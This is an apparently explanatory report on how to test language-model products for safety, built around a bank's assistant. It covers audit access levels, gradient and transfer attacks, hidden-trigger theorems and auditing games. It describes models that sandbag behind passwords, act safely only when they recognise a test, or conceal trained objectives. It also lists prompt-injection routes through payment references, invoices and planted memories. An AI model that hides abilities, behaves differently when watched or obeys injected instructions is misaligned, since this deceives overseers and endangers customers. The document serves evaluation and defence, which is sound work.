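A tester who has the model's weights can compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen output, such as the probability of a harmful reply. The tester can use the gradient to choose which changes to try, rather than trying them blindly.

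A tester with the weights can also alter a model's activations partway through its computation and check whether it then produces harmful output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that some failures are easier to find this way, because a model's activations represent important concepts more abstractly than any particular wording does. A model that stays safe under such changes has passed a harder test than a list of prompts. A failure is more difficult to interpret, since there may be no text that would produce the same activations in real use.

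Safety training may leave a harmful ability in place and only stop the model from displaying it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning (further training) on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. If a few examples bring back a complex ability, the model very probably had it already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it.

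The labels for levels of access are imprecise. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an ordinary API. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. A list of what the tester could see and change is therefore more useful to readers than the name of an access level.

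### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit, even if the product's users will only ever have black-box access. Their strongest argument is that a tester with only one endpoint can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. They are right, but the operator can solve this by turning the filter off for some requests, without giving the tester access to the weights.

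Casper and colleagues also argue that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and have missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). A tester with the weights can't try every input either, but can search more efficiently. For models that take images, following the gradient is much more effective than unguided search, because the brightness of a pixel can change by tiny steps. Text is harder to search this way because it can only change by whole tokens. They acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that attacks written or guided by people are among the most effective. For text, gradients are mainly useful for adding variety to the attacks, since they can lead to strings of apparent nonsense that cause failures but that no person would think of trying.

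They are also concerned that a black-box result can mislead. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. This is a good reason to keep test questions secret, which a tester can do with only endpoint access. If the model itself has learned to perform differently in tests, that is a reason for deeper access.

Black-box testers can ask a model to explain a decision, but the explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the decision. Casper and colleagues suggest examining the model's internals instead, and give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample replies.

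A capable model would almost certainly encode a political view that the user had just stated, so the classifier would succeed whether or not the model flattered the user. A classifier might also fail because it is a poor one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. Their survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of such research.

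Finally, Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests do little to help developers fix a fault. This limitation matters to the company that trains the model, but much less to a bank deciding whether to release a product.

Most attackers also have only black-box access, which is an argument against needing the model's internals. If skilled people attack the bank's app for months under realistic conditions and fail, the bank has good evidence about what outsiders can do through the app. But a tester usually has days or weeks, while attackers can take as long as they like. A tester with access to gradients can make up some of the difference by finding in a week what outsiders might find in a year. The argument also doesn't hold if an attacker can get the weights, through a leak or because the developer published them, or can fine-tune the model through an API.

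A tester without the weights can get some of the benefit of access by running a gradient search on an open model and trying the resulting attacks on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Transfer is less dependable now, at least for planted instructions. In a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks that had worked on an open Qwen model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Any attack that transfers reveals a real weakness in the closed model, but if none do, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

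### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* treats the coverage problem mathematically, through its model with a hidden switch that test inputs rarely turn on. If the condition for unsafe behaviour appears in 1 of every 100,000 test prompts, the probability that 10,000 independent prompts meet it at least once is:

`1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%`

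A 95% chance of meeting the condition takes about 300,000 prompts, roughly nine times as many as in the Singapore pilot.

The paper's main theorem concerns a tester who draws m prompts at random and then estimates the rate of harm in use. Let ε be the share of test prompts that meet the condition, δ the share of real requests that meet it, and L the difference in the rate of harm when it is met. Whatever method of estimation the tester uses, there is a model for which the average error is at least:

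`(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ`

Suppose 20% of real requests meet the condition and all of them lead to harm, so δ = 0.2 and L = 1. With the test above, the error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same replies unless the condition is met, so the tester can't tell them apart if no test request meets it. The bound is cautious, because a tester who doesn't know whether the true rate is 0% or 20% can do no better than guess 10%, which is wrong by 10 points in both cases.

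The theorem assumes that the unsafe model gives no sign of its other behaviour outside the condition and that the tester has no sample of real requests. In this example, if the bank can supply a few hundred anonymised customer questions, about a fifth of them will meet the condition, and the problem will be obvious.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* has a separate theorem for testers who choose each prompt in response to earlier replies. It scatters the condition randomly over all possible inputs, so that no strategy can find it faster than chance. The lower limit on the error is then:

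`(ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε)`

In the example, this limit is about two in a million. It is tiny because a randomly scattered condition is, on average, as rare in use as in the test. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that clever questioning can't find a condition that real users meet every day.

The paper uses cryptography to create a condition that is rare in tests but present in every real use. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever runs the product uses the key to stamp every real request, and the model behaves unsafely only if the stamp is valid. No feasible amount of black-box testing can distinguish this model from a safe one. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester being unable to compute the function. Somebody must also build the mechanism deliberately.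 Even then, a tester who obtained one stamped request and resent it would trigger the unsafe behaviour.

The last theorem is about white-box access. It assumes that the tester has a classifier that detects the condition from inside the model, and gives a number of samples sufficient to estimate the rate of harm:

`m ≥ 18 / (γ² × t²) × ln(12 / η)`

Here t is the acceptable error, η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and γ measures the classifier's quality. If the classifier is right 90% of the time both when the condition is present and when it is absent, γ is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 62,000 real requests and the same number of test prompts.

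This is a poor argument for internal access. A tester who has real requests could send them to the endpoint and score the replies, and by a standard bound a sample of about 740 would be enough. The advantage in the theorem comes from the real requests rather than from access to the model's internals. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the number of prompts the classifier flags as equal to the size of the whole sample, although the condition is rare in tests.

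According to the paper, the theorems describe worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such a switch. Its everyday examples are easier to deal with. A self-driving car may rarely encounter snow in tests and then drive through it on every trip in the north, but a tester who thinks of snow can add it to the tests. The difficult conditions are the ones that nobody thinks of or that a test can't easily reproduce.

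### When the condition is that nobody is testing

A model might behave well because it recognises a test. It would then behave unsafely when a request looks real, which could be true of almost every request in use and almost none in a benchmark. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which frontier models behaved differently during evaluations and could lower their performance to match a weaker system's.

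The effect on a safety score depends on how often the model recognises a test:

`measured harm = (1 − share of tests recognised) × harm when not recognised`

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and answers those safely, but gives harmful replies to 20% of the others. The measured rate of harmful replies would be 2%, a tenth of the rate in use. A run of 1,000 prompts would still produce about 20 harmful replies, so the tester would find the problem but underestimate how often it occurs. If the model recognised every test prompt, even a million more of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

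A tester can check through an endpoint whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by sending the same harmful requests in two forms, one written like a benchmark and one like a real conversation, with typing errors, irrelevant details and half-finished questions. A higher rate of harmful responses to the realistic form is a warning sign, although the change in wording could also be responsible. For an agent, the tools and data should be realistic too, since a bank account with round balances and a customer named Test User is easy to recognise as a test.

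The full reasoning text can help separate these explanations, because the model may write that it suspects a test. The tester can then compare the model's behaviour in runs with and without such remarks. A lack of remarks is less informative, since a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Auditing games

To test whether deeper access helps, several research teams have hidden a fault in a model and asked auditors to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Four attempts on one model are too few to measure what any kind of access contributes, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

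Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. A red team of three or four people prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, and a blue team of the same size had to decide which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. Before this game, the teams held a trial with simpler models.

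| Stage | What the blue team could use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with simpler models | Transcripts and prompting | 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbagging models |
| Final game, phase one | Transcripts, prompting and activations | 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Final game, phase two | Fine-tuning as well | 80 person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

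In phase one, the blue team wrongly accused all three honest models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a real weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. Classifiers that read the activations correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered them in honest models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this game as a case where black-box access was not enough, but the blue team also had access to the activations, and that was not enough either.

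Fine-tuning was more successful. A single correct example from the test brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance without the password. This avoids the limit on black-box testing, because the tester doesn't have to meet the rare condition if training can remove its effect. Examples from other tests did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Fine-tuning also improved some honest models, which is why the blue team still misclassified three of the five. An improvement after fine-tuning therefore didn't reliably show that a model had been hiding its ability.

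Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. Their study used ten models and one blue team, too few to give reliable detection rates.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit many times because it keeps no memory of earlier audits. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

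| Additional tool | What it requires | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | A chat API with a system prompt | 35.5 |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Input without the chat format | 58.0 |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | Control of the role markers | 53.2 |
| Many varied openings for the model's reply | Caller-written assistant text | 51.6 |
| Changes to activations intended to make the model honest | White-box access | 22.3 |

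Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the agent performed best with black-box tools, by which they mean tools that require no view of the model's internals. But none of the three best tools works through an ordinary chat endpoint, where the user can send only the next message. A tester of the bank's app would have access closer to that in the first row, but without control of the system prompt. For finding hidden behaviours, control over the exact sequence of tokens may therefore be more useful than a view of the activations, and it should be easier for a provider to grant.

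The tools also needed a second model to write many varied inputs. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, at 34.5% to 35.0%. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

White-box tools helped in some cases. The easiest models to audit were those that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On these, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that a person may be able to interpret. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, it raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but the agent succeeded in 15 with the best black-box tools.

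The gains disappeared on harder models that had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the tested models most resembles a future system with a fault that no one planted.

Part of the problem was that models with altered activations often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent or an experienced person might do better, so the comparison is stronger evidence about this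 auditor's ability than about how useful internal access could be at best.

### What outside testers can get

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as the public, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few received early access through an API, rarely more than a few weeks before release. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research had deeper access in trials with companies. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, even this was limited to testing through an API, some unpublished documents, reasoning text, model versions without the usual safeguards, one staff interview and companies' private assurances on specific points. Some companies supplied only fixed examples of reasoning text, not the text for every request.

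Several of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they are well placed to know what companies shared, although they also have an interest in wider access. The list doesn't include weights or complete activations. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried secure hardware that lets a tester run an evaluation without exposing either side's secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

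Deeper audits also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the most basic of their proposed audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. The level with full white-box access would cost several million dollars a year, and they consider it very difficult to achieve now. A bank that builds on an open model can avoid part of this problem because anyone can download the weights and test them.

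### Matching access to the claim

A tester can choose the level of access by asking how the claim being tested could be false even if the test found nothing wrong. The tester then needs only enough access to detect such a case.

| Claim | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|
| The product can cause a particular harm | An ordinary account; one confirmed case is enough |
| Harm is rare among ordinary users | The endpoint, a sample of real requests, and records of the system's actions |
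| The company detects and bans attackers | Ordinary accounts that get no special treatment |
| The product resists skilled outsiders | The endpoint, high rate limits, and attackers who adapt over a long period |
| The model resists attacks without help from filters | The same model with the filters off |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without safeguards, and fine-tuning on correct examples of the task |
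| The safeguards would survive theft or publication of the weights | The weights and the ability to fine-tune them |
| The training data contain no customer records | The data |
| The model has no hidden objective | No level is sufficient at present, though weights, reasoning text and training data can add evidence |

More access can make some tests impossible. If a company exempts a tester's account from its usual limits and monitoring, the tester can't find out whether the monitoring works. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone testing the monitoring needs legal protection most, because the test may break the terms of use.

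Even a tester who has enough access in principle may miss an ability that the model has, for example by fine-tuning it on poor examples. Before relying on a negative result, the tester should try the method on a model with a known hidden ability, such as one of the password-locked models published by Taylor and colleagues. If the method can't find the ability there, its failure to find one in the bank's model is little evidence that the ability is absent.

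If the provider refuses the necessary access, the bank should narrow its claim. It can say that the assistant refused all 1,000 of the tester's requests to explain money laundering, sent through the app in October, but not that the assistant is unable to explain it.

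## Scoring the replies and reporting what was not tested

Even the narrow claim that the assistant refused all 1,000 requests holds only if 1,000 complete replies came back and a judge classified each one correctly. In a long test, some requests get no reply, some replies stop partway through, and judges make mistakes. An attack success rate alone doesn't show how often these problems occurred.

### Six outcomes

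A harness that reads one text field tends to sort attempts into successes and failures for the attacker. With the full response, a tester can separate at least six outcomes:

| Outcome | What the log contains | How a text-only harness may score it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | Complete text that meets the judge's definition of harm | Success |
| Refusal | Complete text in which the model declines | Failure |
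| Block | An error code or a filter's stock sentence | Failure, or left out |
| Truncated reply | Text that stops at the length limit | Judged on its opening alone |
| Timeout | Nothing within the harness's time limit | Failure, or left out |
| Rate-limit error | Status code 429 | Retried, or left out |

A complete reply can also be neither harmful nor a refusal, for example when the model misunderstands a disguised request and answers a harmless one instead. These replies need their own label because a more capable model might have understood the request. Settings such as garak's time limit and skip codes affect how many attempts end without a usable reply.

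Suppose a tester sends the bank's assistant 1,000 attack prompts and gets 600 complete replies, 30 of them harmful. A filter blocks 80 prompts, 150 replies reach the length limit, 50 requests time out and 120 end in rate-limit errors. The tester could report any of three figures:

`harmful / all attempts = 30 / 1,000 = 3.0%`

`harmful / complete replies = 30 / 600 = 5.0%`

`(harmful + unscored) / all attempts = (30 + 150 + 50 + 120) / 1,000 = 35%`

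The 3.0% figure counts every attempt without a complete reply as a failed attack. This is right for the 80 blocks, but the outcome of the other 320 attempts is unknown. The 5.0% figure leaves out both the blocks and the 320 unknown attempts, so it is closer to a rate for the model behind the filter. If the 320 resembled the rest, the best estimate for the whole system would be 30 out of 680, or 4.4%. If all 320 had succeeded, the rate would be 35%.

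Random variation adds much less uncertainty here than the unscored attempts do. For 30 harmful replies out of 600, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 7.0%. Sending more prompts would narrow that interval, but it would not narrow the range from 3.0% to 35% if a third of the attempts still went unscored.

The unscored attempts probably differ from the scored ones. A refusal often takes two sentences, while harmful instructions can run to pages, so a length limit mostly cuts off replies where the model has begun to comply. Timeouts are more likely when a prompt triggers searches and tool calls, and a payment may go through after the harness has stopped waiting. Rate-limit errors usually depend on how fast the tester sends requests, so leaving them out distorts the result less, unless the operator uses rate limits as a defence.

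A tester can resolve most of this uncertainty by resending the unscored prompts. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, uses a fixed rule for this. Its harness allows 2,048 tokens per reply, and after an empty reply or a temporary error it retries up to twice with 8,192 tokens and logs each recovery. A safety tester should also resend prompts whose replies were cut off at the length limit. If the assistant can take actions, the tester should first check that the earlier request changed nothing, because a retry could repeat a payment.

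Suppose all 320 prompts produce complete replies the second time, and 24 of those replies are harmful. The rate is then 54 out of 1,000, or 5.4%, higher than 3.0% and 5.0% but far below the 35% limit. Each prompt should count once, because taking the worst of several replies would give the resent prompts more chances to produce a harmful reply than the others had.

### Choosing what to divide by

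The right denominator depends on what the test measures. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong. This rule is strict for a test of ability, because a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. The equivalent rule in a safety test, counting every missing reply as a failed attack, is lenient because a system that often times out will look safe.

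*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, reports model refusals and provider blocks as shares of all attempts, so readers can compare the two rates directly. It calculates the agent's pass rate only from runs that returned a valid decision. Runs that produce no output count as "not blocked", so frequent crashes would lower the reported rate of refusals and blocks.

For the bank's assistant, the simplest solution is to publish the count for each outcome. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need, and a later tester who uses a longer time limit can see which counts changed.

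### Repeated tries and runs with no successes

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated. One that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says evaluators need to make clear what kind of use they measured. One of its examples contrasts a single attempt with a user who asks the same question in hundreds of different ways.

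As with CAISI's five attacker goals, an average can hide large differences between goals. If attempts at one goal in 100 always succeeded and attempts at the others always failed, the average would still be 1%, but repeated attempts would not achieve any more goals. A single attempt at each goal can't distinguish this from a 1% chance at every goal, but ten attempts at each usually can, because the successes will either be spread across several goals or all belong to one. The report should therefore include the share of goals achieved within a fixed number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt.

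A run with no successes also has a margin of error. If an attack had a 1% success rate, 300 independent tries would all fail only about 5% of the time:

`0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%`

If none of 300 tries succeeds, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of tries with no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so 60 tries give a limit of about 5%.

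This limit applies only to the channel, interface and kinds of attack tested. If all 300 attacks were typed messages, the limit does not cover instructions in an invoice. The attempts must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of ten requests would not be. If the judge misses one harmful reply in six, the limit rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

A limit of 1% per try still allows a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. To claim with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 5,800 independent tries without a success. Few testers can run that many for every kind of attack, so a bank that lets customers retry freely should be cautious about relying on 300 tries without a success.

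### What counts as harm

All these calculations assume that the judge can recognise a harmful reply. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers made that decision in 76 papers that test language models by attacking them. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to whatever classifier or judge model they used.

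Definitions of a successful attack can differ a great deal. In one example, a user asks for fake news, and the model writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases will find none and count the reply as a successful attack, but someone who asks whether the text could plausibly cause harm may disagree.

Wan and colleagues measured the effect of the judge by scoring the same 2,080 replies with eight automated evaluators. The replies came from two attacks on two small Llama models, using 520 harmful requests. The paper's first author also labelled the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3. The automated evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

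The table covers four of the evaluators and both models together. The last two columns follow from the published error counts.

| Evaluator | Labelled successes it missed | Other replies it counted | Total counted as successes | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 48 | 4.6 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 | 6.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 | 3.2 |
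| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 | 5.6 |

OpenAI Moderation counted 58 replies, ten more than the person did, but the person also counted only 13 of those 58. The tool missed many successful requests for fake news because it has no category for misinformation, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. These errors largely cancelled out in the total, so a tester who checked only the overall rate would think the tool a fairly good judge.

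Similarly, when harm is rare, a judge can agree with people on most replies and still be unreliable on the harmful ones. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but 918 of those were failed attacks. Of the 48 replies the person labelled as successes, 39 were among the 112 on which the evaluators disagreed.

The choice of judge could also reverse a comparison between the models. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% to 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, at 7.7% to 3.5%. The human labels showed little difference between the two. A single judge's rate can also change with the threshold for success. With one judge that scored from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

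All eight judges found the other attack, which changes the model's activations, far more effective, by 58 to 91 percentage points, so that conclusion didn't depend on the judge. The study's models are old and its labels come from one person, so the exact percentages are poor guides to current systems. The study is still good evidence that small differences between low rates may come from the judge. A bank comparing two versions of its assistant will often be looking at such differences.

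### Checking the judge

The effect of a judge's errors depends on how common harm is:

`share flagged = harm × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − harm) × false-alarm rate`

Suppose 30 of the assistant's 600 complete replies (5%) are harmful. If the judge misses 10% of harmful replies and flags 5% of safe ones, it will flag about 27 of the 30 harmful replies and 28 or 29 of the 570 safe ones. The reported rate would be about 9%, nearly double the true rate, even though the judge classifies about 95% of replies correctly.

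A person can quickly read the 56 or so flagged replies and remove the false alarms. The person should also read 100 randomly chosen replies from the rest. If none of them is harmful, the zero-success calculation gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of unflagged replies that are harmful, so the judge may have missed up to about 16. The report should give this limit along with the corrected rate. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the judge's version, prompt and cutoff as well, and checking whether the conclusion holds under a second judge.

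A judge may also refuse to judge. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how a judge's prompt affects its verdicts, found that one model declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none. A harness may wrongly record these refusals as badly formatted verdicts. In a safety test, a judge is probably most likely to decline the most harmful replies, so leaving them out would lower the reported rate of harmful replies. If the judge declined 20 of the 600 replies and found 30 harmful ones among the rest, the true share could be from 5.0% to 8.3%, even if all its verdicts were correct, so a person should read those 20 first.

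For the bank's assistant, these checks apply only to the text. Tool calls need separate rules, since a refusal can accompany a payment.

### A benchmark with a clearly stated scope

Published benchmarks face the same problems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) details what was tested and what was left out. The benchmark, from an industry group that develops shared benchmarks for AI, covers attacks in a single text message on eight open models. It excludes multi-turn conversations, images, tools and agents, attempts to extract system prompts, and attacks that need access to the model's weights or training.

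The test starts with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, privacy and hate. Each model receives every request in plain form and again after a known jailbreak technique has transformed it. The resilience gap is the drop in the share of safe replies:

`resilience gap = safe replies to plain requests − safe replies under attack`

The overall share of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Almost all of this rise came from the three smaller models, those with up to 31 billion parameters by the benchmark's classification. Their average rise was about 21 points, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger models.

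Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreak techniques, or failed to understand the transformed requests. The judges may also have failed to decode some harmful replies. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

A tester who gets such a result can apply the same techniques to harmless requests. If the model refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the form of the message. If it answers a different question from the one asked, it probably didn't understand the message. Maple and colleagues are considering testing refusals triggered by the jailbreak's form separately from those triggered by the harmful request itself.

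The 11.08% baseline doesn't estimate how often models respond unsafely to ordinary harmful requests, because Maple and colleagues chose requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models in an earlier screening. Each category also has only 192 plain replies, from eight models given 24 requests each, and the 1.56% rate for violent crime comes from just three unsafe replies. The rise to 16.67% under attack is still large enough to matter, but small differences between categories could easily be chance.

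An automated judge gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe, though a search for refusal phrases could easily miss it.

Maple and colleagues checked the judge models against 859 human-labelled replies. The combination they chose classified 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to increase false alarms. The human labels also have limits, because nine people labelled an initial 40 replies and only one person labelled the rest.

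Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judges had flagged 37.9% of its safe replies, the overall unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, even with no harmful replies, but the reported rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. The judges must have raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark replies than on the labelled ones. Nobody knows how many fewer, so a reader can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

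Maple and colleagues also disclose several problems. Two of the ten selected models dropped out when a hosting company changed its service. One of the 12 attacks is missing from the results because the judges couldn't assess it reliably. One of the tested models had helped generate prompts for an attack, which may have made that model look more vulnerable. The previous version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points, and they explain that the new, lower figure isn't evidence of progress because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed.

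The benchmark would give the bank information about one part of the risk if the assistant used one of the eight models. It can't show how the bank's filters would change the results, whether a stranger's invoice could trigger a payment, or how the assistant would handle an attacker who adapts over several turns.

### What testers should disclose

The main US guidance on automated benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft by CAISI, part of the US standards agency, NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for evaluating language models and agents. Following it is voluntary, and NIST invited comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

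A more detailed list for outside testers is available in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The network's ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, and its document builds on CAISI's draft. Among the things it tells evaluators to record or report are:

- the model version, the provider and any known details of how the provider runs the model
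- the version of the test code, the prompt templates, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- whether the safeguards were on or off, and the reason for that choice
- the number of tries per item and the method of combining them
- full logs for both the model and the judge
- a measure of uncertainty for the results
- any remarks in which the model shows that it suspects a test

The document also recommends checking the judge against human labels on a representative sample and sorting failures into categories. These two steps would address most of the problems in the run of 1,000 attacks.

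However, it focuses on tests of what models can do and excludes attempts to defeat safeguards and tests of agents. A tester of the bank's assistant can use the list for record-keeping but also has to report the attacks that the endpoint made impossible.

ISED's broader guidance advises evaluators to state the purpose of the test, its limitations and any conflict of interest, which for the bank would include who paid the tester. It also recommends withholding details that would help an attacker and adjusting the amount of detail for each audience. The bank's developers may need the exact prompts that worked so they can fix the fault, while a public report can describe the class of attack and give the counts.

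### A reporting table for the bank's assistant

The table below is an invented report on a test through the bank's app. The tester had several customer accounts and could send small payments to them, but had no access to the bank's logs or document store. The first row uses the original run, before the tester resent any prompts.

| Class of attack | Capability needed | Does the endpoint offer it? | Tested? | Result |
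|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single text prompts | Sending a message | Yes | Yes, 1,000 attempts | 30 harmful: 3.0% of attempts, 5.0% of complete replies, 35% at most |
| Escalating conversations | A session that keeps earlier turns | Yes | No, for lack of time | No result |
| Invented assistant turns | Editable history | No | Not possible | No result; app customers can't do this either |
| Attacker's own system prompt | Control of the system prompt | No | Not possible | No result; app customers can't do this either |
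| Instructions in payment references | Paying money into a test account | Yes | Yes, 300 independent attempts | None obeyed; rate below about 1% for this route |
| Instructions in invoices | Adding a document to the bank's store | No | Not possible | No result; any supplier could try this |
| Harmful requests with images | Image upload | Yes | No, harness sent only text | No result |
| Unauthorised payments requested in chat | A record of tool calls | No, only balances before and after | In part, 200 independent attempts | No completed payments; rate below about 1.5%; blocked attempts unknown |
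| False memories used later | Planted content, two sessions and a way to reset memory | In part, no reset | No | No result |
| Leaks between customers | Two accounts | Yes | Yes, 60 independent trials | No leaks; rate below about 5% |
| Search guided by gradients | The model's weights | No | Not possible | No result; possible for anyone who obtains the weights |

"Not possible" means that the tester's access didn't allow the attack, not that the system passed. "No" means that the tester could have run the attack but didn't. In both cases the result should read "No result" rather than 0%, because a spreadsheet will include a zero in an average. Suppose the harness also loaded 500 attacks that depend on images but sent only their text, and none drew a harmful reply. Combining them with the 1,000 text attacks would lower the rate from 3.0% to 2.0%, although the tester had learned nothing about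 how the system handles images.

For the same reason, the table has no overall score. The rows differ in the number of attempts and the kind of harm, and 50 harmless replies don't offset an unauthorised payment. In summary, three of the 11 classes have a full result, one has a partial result, and seven have none.

The notes in the last column show which gaps matter to the app's security and which may not. For example, the tester couldn't send an invoice but any supplier can, so that row should be the bank's first priority. A tester could run the attack on a test copy of the assistant with its own document store.
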